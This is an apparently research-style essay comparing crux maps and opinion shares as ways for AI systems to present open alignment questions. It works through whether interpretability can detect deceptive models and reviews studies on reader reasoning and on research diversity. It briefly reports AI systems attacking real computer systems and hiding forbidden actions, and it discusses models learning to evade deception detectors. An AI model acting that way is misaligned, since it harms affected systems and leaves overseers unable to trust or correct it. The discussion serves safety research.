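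Even these changes may be too large. A team may drop a feasible goal because another is more urgent. Lindsey gives reasons of this kind, saying that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic needs people to investigate why. A paper showing where the attempt at full explanation failed would be stronger evidence against legibility.

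The update gives the reader little reason to change her mind about transfer or hiding, because it doesn't report a test of old detectors on a new model, or of detectors after long training that rewards deception. Google DeepMind's team does expect enough training pressure to break any method that uses a model's internals to influence what the model learns, which is relevant to hiding. A developer could reduce this pressure by not training models against its detectors, so the answer may depend partly on company policy.

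Lindsey's concern that models will reveal less in their written reasoning does not belong among the four cruxes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares the concern and warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. That would increase the need for interpretability without making it more accurate, so the concern would be a crux for a different question, such as whether to spend more on interpretability research.

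### The finished answer

An assistant could put all this together as follows.

> Will interpretability, meaning any method that reads a model's internal activity, be reliable enough by the end of 2036 to be a primary defence against deceptive models? Amodei bet in 2025 on dependable diagnosis within five to ten years, and Cammarata thinks models are already mostly legible. Google DeepMind's team expects a useful but imprecise tool that supports other defences. Hendrycks and Hiscott think explaining models through their smallest parts has failed, and would study higher-level patterns. Much depends on four claims. The percentages after each show where someone who now says 20% might end up if the claim proved true or false. The first claim is that detectors built on one model will work on its successors (45% or 5%). It would gain support if detectors frozen before a new model was trained caught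 99% of the deceptions planted in it, and lose support if they caught under 90%. Good results so far come from existing models. The second is that tools can describe a model's unspoken thoughts accurately enough to act on (41% or 11%). It would gain support if they found 95% of planted goals and wrongly flagged fewer than one honest conversation in 10,000. Current tools help auditors but invent details. The third is that models will not learn to hide deception from detectors (35% or 10%). It would lose support if detection rates fell after long training on tasks that reward deception. The answer may depend on whether developers train models against their detectors. The fourth, which is contested, is that researchers can understand most of a leading model part by part (35% or 15%). Cammarata asks whether single neurons have clear jobs, and reports that about 90% do in one open model. Anthropic's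 team asked how the parts work together to produce behaviour, and has found a full account difficult. The claim would gain support if researchers correctly predicted what happens when they alter many parts at once. Anthropic already uses tools that describe unspoken thoughts in its monitors, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

The fourth claim is rightly marked because one finding could settle Cammarata's version and leave Anthropic's open. For example, researchers might find that every neuron has a clear function but still not understand how neurons combine.

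### Coverage and validity

Two measures can check whether the answer presents the right positions:

coverage = reference positions that the answer includes / all reference positions

validity = positions in the answer that people actually hold / all positions in the answer

The first comes from the reward that Fu and colleagues used to train their models. A position in the answer matches a reference position only if each is the other's closest counterpart and the two are similar enough in meaning. The software then removes both, so one vague sentence can't match several reference positions. It also masks words from the question, because shared vocabulary makes unrelated positions look alike.

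The second measure is a simple way to apply a requirement from Wu and Bodhwani, who ask for evidence that real people hold or accept each view in an answer. They point out that a diverse answer can still include views that nobody in the relevant population supports.

The reference positions for the worked answer are the four it names and a fifth from Yudkowsky. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that discovering a moderately capable system's plan to kill people does not show anyone how to build a more capable one without such a plan. The answer omits his position, so its coverage is 4/5, or 80%. All four positions it includes have a named holder, so its validity is 4/4, or 100%.

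Adding a sentence about Yudkowsky would raise coverage to 100%, but none of the four cruxes would lead a reader to his position. The added sentence should say that he doubts detecting deception is enough to prevent it, and that a better detector would not resolve this doubt.

Both scores are easy to inflate. If the same person writes the answer and chooses the references, any position their search missed will be absent from both the answer and the references. Coverage also depends on how positions are grouped. If the answer had combined Amodei and Cammarata into one "optimistic" position, it would have matched only one of their two references, and coverage would have been 60%. Naming a holder is fairly weak evidence of validity, because that person may object to the wording. A stricter test would be to ask all the holders whether they accept the sentence about them.

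An assistant trained only for coverage could learn to invent positions. Fu and colleagues' reward also includes uniqueness, the number of distinct positions divided by the number presented. Adding four distinct invented positions to the answer would leave coverage at 80% and uniqueness at 100% but lower validity to 50%.

### False balance

Neither measure accounts for how many people hold each view, so an answer can score 100% on both and still make a rare view look as common as the majority's. This is called false balance, and the standard example is news coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported in 2004 that about 53% of sampled articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural causes explain it, though scientists overwhelmingly accepted the first.

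There is no good reason to believe that each position in the worked answer has about a quarter of the field behind it, though a reader might assume so because each gets one sentence. Cammarata presents his view as a break with what much of the field thought, and it may have few supporters so far.

The problem is also harder in interpretability than in climate science, where the consensus rests on a great deal of evidence. Opinion about neurons formed around a few early examples that Cammarata says researchers misread. If he is right and few researchers agree with him, that would mainly be because his essay is new. An assistant should tell readers roughly how common each view is, without treating rare views as refuted.

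### The Longterm Wiki's crux pages

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, tries to do this by putting a percentage beside each position. Its page *Misuse Risk Cruxes*, last edited in December 2025, covers 13 questions. Each entry describes the current evidence and lists the positions, some of their holders, the policy each position implies, and findings under the heading "Would Update On". On how much AI helps people who want to cause harm, the positions are significant help (30–45%), modest help (35–45%) and minimal help (20–30%).

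These ranges have no source. The page's introduction presents the first two as what people "say", as if they came from a survey, but it names no survey or sample. They could instead be the writers' own probabilities. In another entry, the position that an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack within ten years is more than 50% likely has a range of 15–30%, which might be the share of experts who believe it or the probability that it is true. That entry lists no one who holds the position with the highest range, 40–55%.

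The figures that the wiki presents as evidence are easier to trace, with mixed results:

- The page reports that AI scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. This matches figures that OpenAI published, though the higher score belonged to a specialised coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the page's table calls it only GPT-5.1.
- The page credits the claim that people detect 24.5% of fake videos to "Academic studies", which is not enough to identify one.
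- It gives a Deloitte forecast that American losses from AI-enabled fraud would go from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $10 billion in 2027. Deloitte's figure for 2027 was $40 billion, so the page has turned a steep rise into a fall.
- The Longterm Wiki's summary of interpretability says that deception detection achieves "only 25-39% hint rate". The numbers match a 2025 Anthropic study of how often two models admitted in their written reasoning that they had used a hint. That study tested whether the models' reasoning was candid, not whether interpretability could catch them lying.
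- The same summary credits interpretability with over 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's 2024 paper did train a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features, but about 65% of them never became active in a large sample of text.

The last two errors would affect the worked answer. An assistant that copied the hint rate would understate how well detectors work, and one that copied the feature count would overstate how much of a model researchers have mapped.

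The "Would Update On" field is a good idea, but the page fills it in unevenly. The entry on whether standards for labelling the origin of images and video will spread lists full adoption by a major platform such as Meta or TikTok, so a reader can tell what to look for and which answer it would support. But the entry on how much AI helps attackers lists "Rigorous red-team studies with real capability measurement", which is a kind of study, not a result. The page's own evidence includes such a study, in which teams with a language model planned biological attacks no better than teams without one. The entry doesn't say how much that finding should change a reader's view, or what finding would have changed it in the other direction.

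### Adding shares to the map

An assistant can correct false balance by giving the actual opinion shares for each crux, or by putting a single line beside the crux map with the shares for the conclusion.

Opinion shares for each crux show where people disagree. For the claim about hiding, the assistant could add that 84% of voters in CaML's open poll thought deceptive AIs would be able to hide, while CaML's panel was almost evenly split. There don't seem to be comparable polls for the other three claims, and giving a number for only one claim may make it look like the most important. Majority views on the cruxes can also contradict the majority view on the conclusion, as in the discursive dilemma.

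The single line avoids that contradiction and takes up less space, but it requires a survey on the conclusion, and no published survey seems to ask this question. Estimates of effort are a tempting substitute. An online review of AI safety research puts the number of full-time researchers at 100 to 200 for *Reverse engineering*, 50 to 100 for *Monitoring concepts* and 30 to 60 for *Other interpretability*. Reverse engineering therefore gets somewhere between 38% and 71% of the total. But people may work on a long shot because success would be valuable, or because an employer pays for it. Nanda appears in the lists for both of the other areas despite his doubts. An honest line for the worked answer would be:

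> There appears to be no published survey of alignment researchers on this question, so the order and length of these positions don't reflect how many people hold them.

Readers may misjudge how common a view is even when an answer states its share accurately. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, people who saw a count of the experts on each side of an issue were less able to tell strong agreement from real division if they also read a comment from each side. An assistant that knows a view is rare should therefore state its share and give it less space, while keeping the evidence that would change people's minds about it.

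## How readers and scientists reason with structured answers

Readers have to think through more to use a crux map than to use a count of experts, so a crux map could mislead them more easily, or it could make them think harder. No experiment seems to have directly compared crux maps with opinion shares. The gains in CruxBench came from AI forecasters that were also given the answers to the cruxes, which people reading about an open question don't have. The closest studies of people compare other ways of presenting reasons, often on questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

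### Two opposing advisers or one

In 2025 researchers tested whether AI debate helps people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Some participants watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides of a claim. Others dealt with a single copy assigned to argue for one answer, sometimes the wrong one. The researchers measured how often participants judged the claims correctly and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

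Debate improved both measures. Accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than with a single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, the gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 points for sceptics. The mainstream group gained more partly because they seemed to do worse than the sceptics with a single adviser. The difference in gains could also be due to chance (p = .13).

A debate, like a crux map, gives the reasons on both sides, but it doesn't identify the claim that the disagreement depends on. The experiment also compared debate with a weak alternative. Participants whose only adviser defended a falsehood never heard the case for the truth, so some of debate's 4 to 10 point advantage probably reflects the harm done by one-sided advice. An opinion share doesn't argue for anything, so giving reasons from both sides might have a smaller advantage over it.

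The claims also differ from alignment questions because evidence already existed on whether they were true, and the adviser defending the truth could cite it. Amodei and Nanda, by contrast, disagree about something that hasn't happened yet.

Opposing reasons don't always help. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decision-making, cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate had little effect on how well groups used AI advice when its main role was to challenge the majority.

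Developers could test answer formats much more cheaply on simulated readers, but a format that works for them might fail with real readers. The debate researchers simulated their human participants by giving AI judges the participants' demographic details and beliefs. After a debate, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people, and the two groups agreed on only about two thirds of claims.

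### Reasons compared with expert agreement

Sacha Altay and colleagues published a more direct comparison in 2022, on attitudes to genetically modified food. Telling people that scientists agree the food is safe made their attitudes more positive. Giving them rebuttals of the common objections had a much larger effect. The researchers found no evidence that a chatbot that let people choose rebuttals was more persuasive than a plain list.

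This supports giving reasons, but the reasons all favored the experts' view. The experiment measured how much people changed their views, and bad arguments might have changed them too. The rebuttals were also much longer than the statement about scientific agreement.

The amount of information in an answer can greatly affect how persuasive it is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. A long crux map might similarly change a reader's mind because it contains so much information, whether or not its cruxes are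 the right ones.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used a task much closer to an open alignment question. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 prompts, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss. For each prompt, four of them scored the three proposals on a five-point scale. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

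Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so the outcome measure was agreement. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in the conversation. Random choices would match half the time.

| Preference | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly confident researcher's, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
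| The same researcher's scores averaged with their partner's | 57% | 44 |
| A strongly confident researcher's, after discussion | 68% | 58 |

Averaging two scores is a small version of pooling opinions, while discussion lets people exchange reasons. Discussion did better here, and partners giving in to each other would not explain why they agreed more with people outside the conversation. But the samples are small, and the 95% margin on the difference between 59% and 68% would be about 17 points even if every comparison were independent. When Baig and colleagues counted every preference, including those held with weak or medium confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after, so the conversations may have changed who felt sure more than they improved judgement.

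The transcripts are informative about what a crux map could fix. Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
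| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 18% |

Only the top row closely matches what a crux map is for. In the second row, people could agree about every fact and still choose differently. One researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple, foundational step, while her partner marked it down for lacking novelty. They understood each other but kept their rankings. Another 37% of the disagreements came from misreadings, unclear text, an ambiguous task or missing background. A clear summary might have prevented these disagreements without mentioning cruxes.

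An assistant would also have to judge which considerations matter, and the models tested were not good at this. The best of them, Fable 5, predicted the researchers' preferences on a filtered set of proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

### Arguments that readers can edit

A reader who distrusts one line of a crux map might want to change it and see what follows. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system for editing arguments this way. It follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which gives each part of an argument one of six roles. The examples below, on interpretability, are made up.

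| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Deception detectors can be a primary defence |
| Grounds | Give evidence for the claim | Detectors catch most deception planted in current models |
| Warrant | Makes the evidence relevant | Detectors that work on current models will work on their successors |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | An old detector still worked on a newer model |
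| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Only for models with similar designs |
| Rebuttal | Says when the claim may fail | Training could teach models to hide deception |

A list of cruxes can obscure the different roles they play in an argument. Here, the claim about successor models is a warrant, and the worry about hiding is a rebuttal. Another good result on a current model would add to the grounds without supporting the warrant, so it should do little to persuade someone who doubts that detectors will transfer. A crux map could make this clear by showing which link in the argument each kind of evidence would strengthen.

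In GroundWork, a language model extracts these parts from a collection of documents, and the user builds a working argument from them. The model can suggest changes, but they take effect only if the user accepts them. If the model has misread a document, the user can reject the misread part in the working argument, while the original extraction stays on record. This would have helped someone checking the report that wrongly attributed to Katja Grace a view she had only quoted.

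Four experts tried the system, one each from consulting, product development, law and immunology. Vink and colleagues found that similar argument structures could go with very different ways of reasoning and of dividing the work with the AI. The experts also distinguished the role of a piece of evidence in an argument from the weight it deserved, which depended on its authority, credibility, recency and context. The worked answer about interpretability does badly by this standard because it reports that good results so far come from existing models, but not who got them or when.

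The study also found a tension between a fixed structure and the flexible way experts work. Readers of a crux map may consider only the entries it provides. If an editable map omitted Yudkowsky's doubt that detecting deception is enough to prevent it, a reader who already shared that doubt could add it, but a newcomer wouldn't know it was missing. Working through conflicting documents is much like researching an alignment question, but four people's experiences can't establish whether editing an argument leads to better conclusions.

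Another approach is to ask readers for their own cruxes. A team at the University of Chicago has built CivicChats, a chatbot for voters deciding on ballot measures. In one mode it presents evenhanded information, in another it argues against the user, and in a third it asks what the user's position depends on and what would change it. Mourad Heddaya, a member of the team, argues that "Endorsements replace deliberation rather than facilitate it". His objection also applies to opinion shares. The team is comparing all three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot, and will measure voters' understanding, their confidence and the quality of their justifications. The results should show whether asking voters for their cruxes is useful, though values often matter more in decisions on ballot measures than in technical forecasts.

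### Structuring a live scientific dispute

Scientists have used a language model to find the crux of a dispute and then run an experiment to test it. People tend to overestimate how many members of a small group they see, whether the group is a few blue marbles among red ones or a few faces from an ethnic minority. Some psychologists concluded that the error is larger when the group is also a minority in the viewer's society. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that this conclusion rested on a single experiment, in which White Americans estimated the proportions of Black and White faces.

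Researchers from both camps then worked together on a study that appeared in June 2026, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues. Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and drafted experiments to test the central disagreements. The researchers refined these drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces in a display and of the participants' communities.

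The test is a good one because it varies both the faces and the participants' communities. If all the participants were White Americans, Black faces might attract attention for some reason unrelated to their being a minority in society. Comparing communities makes the result a double crux, because the faces that people overestimate most should change from one community to another if social experience matters and stay the same if it doesn't.

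Participants overestimated how common minority faces were, and did so even more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in their own community. The result favoured the social explanation, and after seeing it, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses. That is a better outcome than most adversarial collaborations achieve. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of participants said plainly that beliefs had shifted.

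It is unclear how much the language models helped, because Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary adversarial collaboration, and people revised the designs before anyone used them. Willing opponents might have found the same experiment on their own. The researchers suggest that an AI can also make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer, which may matter when neither side wants the other to write the summary.

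A crux that settles a dispute between two camps may be irrelevant to a third. The experiment, for example, didn't answer every question about minority overestimation. Another model explains overestimation as a pull towards what people already expect, and assumes that nobody expects a minority to exceed 50%. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* argues that this can't be the full explanation, because people who saw displays with 45% Black faces gave average estimates above 50%.

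Few alignment disputes are this easy to test. The psychologists could count the faces, create as many displays as they needed and recruit participants from different communities. The claim that detectors will work on successor models comes fairly close, since researchers can test it on each new model. The sceptics and concerned forecasters who spent eight weeks on AI risk had no comparable experiment to run, and their views barely changed.

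### Effort and borrowed confidence

The worked crux map in the previous section is about 350 words, and the made-up opinion-share answer at the start is about 55. At 240 words a minute, the map takes about a minute and a half to read and the opinion-share answer takes 14 seconds. Assessing reasons takes far longer. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five prompts and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or 30 minutes per prompt. Someone choosing a research project for the next year can easily spare that time, but someone who is just curious may skim the map and remember only its percentages.

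A clear layout may not make up for reading in a hurry. In 2010 Christopher Dwyer and colleagues reported that students who read an argument as a diagram remembered more of it than students who read it as text, but did not understand it better. A reader who remembers four neatly listed cruxes could easily mistake that for understanding the debate.

People can also mistake an AI's reasoning for their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. For each decision and for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know about the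 coin flip.

On the four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could be chance (17 percentage points, p = .069), but the five leans together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

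This case is closer to alignment than the COVID-19 claims are, because the participants were experts and no option was clearly right. A balanced crux map wouldn't argue for one side as the agent did, but the assistant still chooses the cruxes. An uninformed reader may reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the map lists what interpretability needs to succeed or what would make it fail. A reader who accepts the assistant's cruxes as readily as these experts accepted the agent's arguments may believe they worked out the answer for themselves. Opinion shares can also sway readers, but they are clearly presented as other people's opinions.

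The coin flip suggests a way to compare the two formats on questions that nobody can answer yet. Researchers could give one group of readers the map of what success requires and a second group the map of what failure requires. Two more groups would read opinion shares, each from a different but defensible survey. All four answers should be about the same length, so that the amount of information doesn't decide the result. On this measure, the better format is the one whose two versions leave readers with more similar views.

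That would measure only how easily an assistant's arbitrary choices sway people. To measure accuracy, researchers would need questions whose answers can later be checked, such as whether a particular detector will work on the next model. They would also need far more data than Baig and colleagues had. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, they would need about 350 independent judgements per format. For a rise from 65% to 70%, they would need about 1,400.

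Asking readers which format they prefer may show only that they like answers that agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a design that separates agreement with a person's decision from agreement with their reasons. Each participant meets three AI advisers across eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matches both the decision that the participant's values favour and the reasons for it, another matches only the decision, and the third matches only the reasons. With crux maps in place of the advisers, the same design could show whether readers value a map for its reasons or for the conclusion they reach from it.

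## Effects on the diversity of research approaches

An AI answer could help each reader judge a question better and still harm the field by leading them all to the same project. Experiments that score readers one at a time would not detect this harm, because it depends on how the whole group divides its effort. A drawback of diversity is that someone has to spend years on an approach that most colleagues expect to fail. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when that is worthwhile.

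### Why a field needs people on the less likely approach

*The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), starts with an example from chemistry. In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe favoured the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and by 1804 the theory had been abandoned. Kitcher imagines that at noon on one day in 1787, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If all chemists had followed the evidence, they would have changed sides at almost the same time. Each would have acted reasonably, but the profession would have put all its effort into one theory when its rival was about as likely to be true.

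Geology did better with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks their persistence was good for the field, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

The diversity of research approaches depends on which theories people work on, and these can differ from the ones they believe. Kitcher points out that working on the less likely theory makes little sense for someone who only wants to hold true beliefs, but it can make sense for someone who cares about what the whole community finds out.

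One of his formulas, with made-up numbers, shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose 100 researchers can work on approach A or approach B. With *n* people working on it, each approach has this chance of success:

P_A = 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20))

P_B = 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20))

With unlimited staff, approach A would have a 60% chance of working and approach B a 30% chance. The first few dozen people raise an approach's chance most of the way to this limit, and each additional person adds less. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B), where P_A and P_B are the chances that each works.

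| On A | On B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 59% | 12% | 64% |
| 80 | 20 | 59% | 19% | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 57% | 26% | 68% |
| 50 | 50 | 55% | 28% | 67% |

Approach A is twice as promising as approach B, yet the field does best with nearly 40 people on B. The hundredth person on A raises its chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points, while moving that person to B would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.6 points.

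The gain from splitting researchers between approaches depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. Kitcher makes the simplifying assumption that at most one of the two can succeed, so their chances of success add up. The best split is then 57 to 43, with an 83% chance of success. But if B can work only if A does, perhaps because both rely on the same assumption, a 60/40 split gives the field a 57% chance, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Similarly, ten interpretability projects are less diverse than they look if they all assume that methods will transfer to future models, because they could all fail for the same reason.

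Kitcher also asks what would happen if scientists only wanted to win a prize, and everyone on a successful approach had an equal chance of getting it. As more people join A, each person's chance of the prize shrinks, so some move to B. With the numbers above, nobody gains by switching once 72 people are on A and 28 are on B, and the field's chance of success is still about 68%. Scientists who only want the prize can therefore divide the work nearly as well as a planner would.

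This can fail if an approach needs many people before it makes progress. In Kitcher's second formula, the chance of success rises slowly at first. If B needed 40 people to reach its full 30% chance, it would have a chance of about 0.06% with one person and about 5% with ten, so nobody would want to go first. Kitcher's remedy is for the head of a laboratory to move a whole team at once.

### What happens as results come in

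Kitcher's researchers know the prospects of each approach from the start. Real researchers learn about them from one another's results, and this can end a good line of work too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between a new treatment and an old one that they already understand well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only two test the new one.

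The new treatment is better, but both tests give mildly discouraging results. After all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all then work on the old treatment, learn nothing more about the new one, and never discover their mistake. The chance of this happening is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard her colleague's result, her estimate would have stayed at 56% and she would have run another test.

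Zollman then simulated groups with different communication patterns, 10,000 times each. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings were slower but more often settled on the better treatment. Other philosophers call this advantage of sparse communication the Zollman effect.

The effect shrinks or disappears under some other settings, although Zollman had written that the ranking of the networks would not depend on them. In his simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with different settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time,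 and it was gone at 52.5%. In groups of 100, the advantage was small even with Zollman's original success rates. The ring got the right answer 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Alignment research might be in the range where the effect matters, because the field is small, its experiments give noisy evidence and its approaches are hard to tell apart. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these models represent. They also think it odd to respond to scarce data by sharing less of it. Researchers who are more stubborn, or more willing to explore, can keep a second approach going without ignoring anyone's results.

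A weaker claim, that a community needs some diversity of belief for a while before it settles, held up in every model they examined. Zollman's (2025) survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that simulations and laboratory experiments consistently find that diversity helps on difficult problems. It does little good on easy ones. Individuals tend to supply too little diversity, because whoever explores a doubtful option bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Even small changes in behaviour can help. In simulations described in *Better than best*, groups whose members moved to any better solution could beat groups whose members always copied the best one, by surveying more options before settling.

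The diversity has to be temporary. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve it can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. A format that merely kept researchers apart would therefore not be an improvement.

### How a reported majority could shrink the spread

Learning what other people think tends to make people's estimates more similar, even when nobody has a reason to conform. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer six questions about geography and crime, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students worked in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each question and earned money only for accuracy. Between estimates they saw the group's average, all 12 individual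 answers or nothing, depending on the question.

Seeing the others' estimates in either form greatly reduced the spread within a group but barely changed the group's collective error. The students also became more confident, although they had little reason to be.

Other studies report more favourable effects of social influence. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends partly on how the first estimates are distributed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people became more accurate after seeing either statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. An opinion share may therefore improve a reader's judgement, but it could also make many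 readers' judgements more alike and lead them to choose the same project.

For example, suppose the 100 researchers don't know which approach is better, and each works on the one they think is more promising. Sixty favour A. Of the 40 who favour B, half give A a 40% chance of being the better approach and half give it 25%. An assistant then tells everyone that 60% of the field favours A, and they treat this as evidence that doubles the odds for A. Those at 40% move to 57% and switch to A. Those at 25% move to 40% and stay with B, so the split is now 80 to 20.

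The assistant then reports the new majority of 80%. If the remaining 20 people treat this as fresh evidence and double the odds again, they also reach 57%, and nobody is left on B. But the second report only reflects how readers reacted to the first and contains no new information about A or B.

In the table above, the first shift lowers the field's chance of success by about 1.5 points, from 68% to 67% after rounding. The second lowers it by about 7 points, to 60%. A modest loss of diversity therefore has little effect, and most of the drop comes when the last people leave the minority approach.

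Zollman's survey describes a related problem called an information cascade. A bag contains either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first person draws two red and one blue, and says red. The second draws two blue and one red, but infers that the first saw at least two reds. That makes red at least as likely as blue, so the second person also says red. If the third and fourth make the same draw as the second, they will say red too. An opinion share would then show unanimous agreement on red, while a list of the marbles drawn would show that seven of the 12 were blue.

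This is an argument for passing on evidence instead of conclusions, which a crux map does more than an opinion share does. But the four medical researchers shared only evidence and still abandoned the better treatment. If every assistant added the same discouraging experiment to its crux map on the same day, the whole field would react to it at once.

Reporting some shares might also spread researchers across approaches. Researchers who learn that 90 of their 100 colleagues are working on A know that A is crowded. Someone who then moved from A to B would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points. A selfish researcher would also have a reason to move, because their chance of winning a prize would rise from about 0.7% to 1.2%. An assistant could therefore report what researchers work on as well as what they believe, provided it clearly distinguished the two, but reliable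 headcounts are hard to find.

### How a crux map could preserve it

A crux map does not show which side has more support, so people who disagree about a crux can read the same map and choose different projects. Suppose a map shows that the value of building a deception detector depends on whether detectors built on one model will work on its successors. This project has a 50% chance of success if they will and a 10% chance if they won't. A second project, finding cheap ways to build a new detector for every model, has a 30% chance either way.

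For someone who gives the crux a probability of *q*, the first project's chance of success is 0.5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). This equals 30% when *q* is 50%. A reader who thinks the crux is 70% likely gets 38% and should build the detector. A reader who thinks it is 30% likely gets 22% and should choose the second project. If 60 of 100 readers put the crux above 50% and 40 put it below, they will split 60 to 40 between the two projects without anyone assigning them.

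The readers in this example choose different projects because they disagree about the crux, and the map does not change that. If they all had the same view of the crux, they would all choose the same project. That is reasonable when an experiment has settled the matter, but newcomers may agree only because they have no view yet and adopt the assistant's.

They could do this without noticing. In the worked answer about interpretability, the starting estimate of 20% and the estimates if detectors transfer (45%) and if they don't (5%) imply a 37.5% chance that detectors will transfer. Newcomers who adopted all three estimates would therefore share that view of the crux, and in the example above they would all choose the second project. An assistant that wants to preserve disagreement should give only the chances if the crux is true and if it is false, and ask readers to supply their own probability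 for the crux.

Even then, some people will ask the assistant what it thinks. The specialists who analysed data with an AI agent chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, and a student choosing a first project probably has weaker views than those specialists had.

### If every map has the same cruxes

A map can also narrow a field by determining which questions people notice. Suppose five independent approaches would each have a 30% chance of success with unlimited staff. If 100 researchers divide evenly among them, with the same diminishing returns as before, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 65%. If every assistant offers a map whose cruxes lead to only two of the approaches, and the researchers divide evenly between those two, the chance falls to 47%. This drop is larger than the one the reported majority caused in the earlier example.

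The three missing approaches might get more attention under opinion shares than on a crux map, which leaves out any approach that answers none of its listed cruxes. A survey that offered them as options would show that 4% of the field favours each one, and interested readers could look them up.

Assistants are more likely to offer the same cruxes when their answers are more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared responses from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 responses to each request from every model, turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how closely the lists matched. A score near 1 means nearly the same text or idea.

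For the 25 models that the paper covers in detail, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen gave an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. If models are also this similar when they identify cruxes, a researcher who consults a second assistant for a fresh perspective may get the same map in different words.

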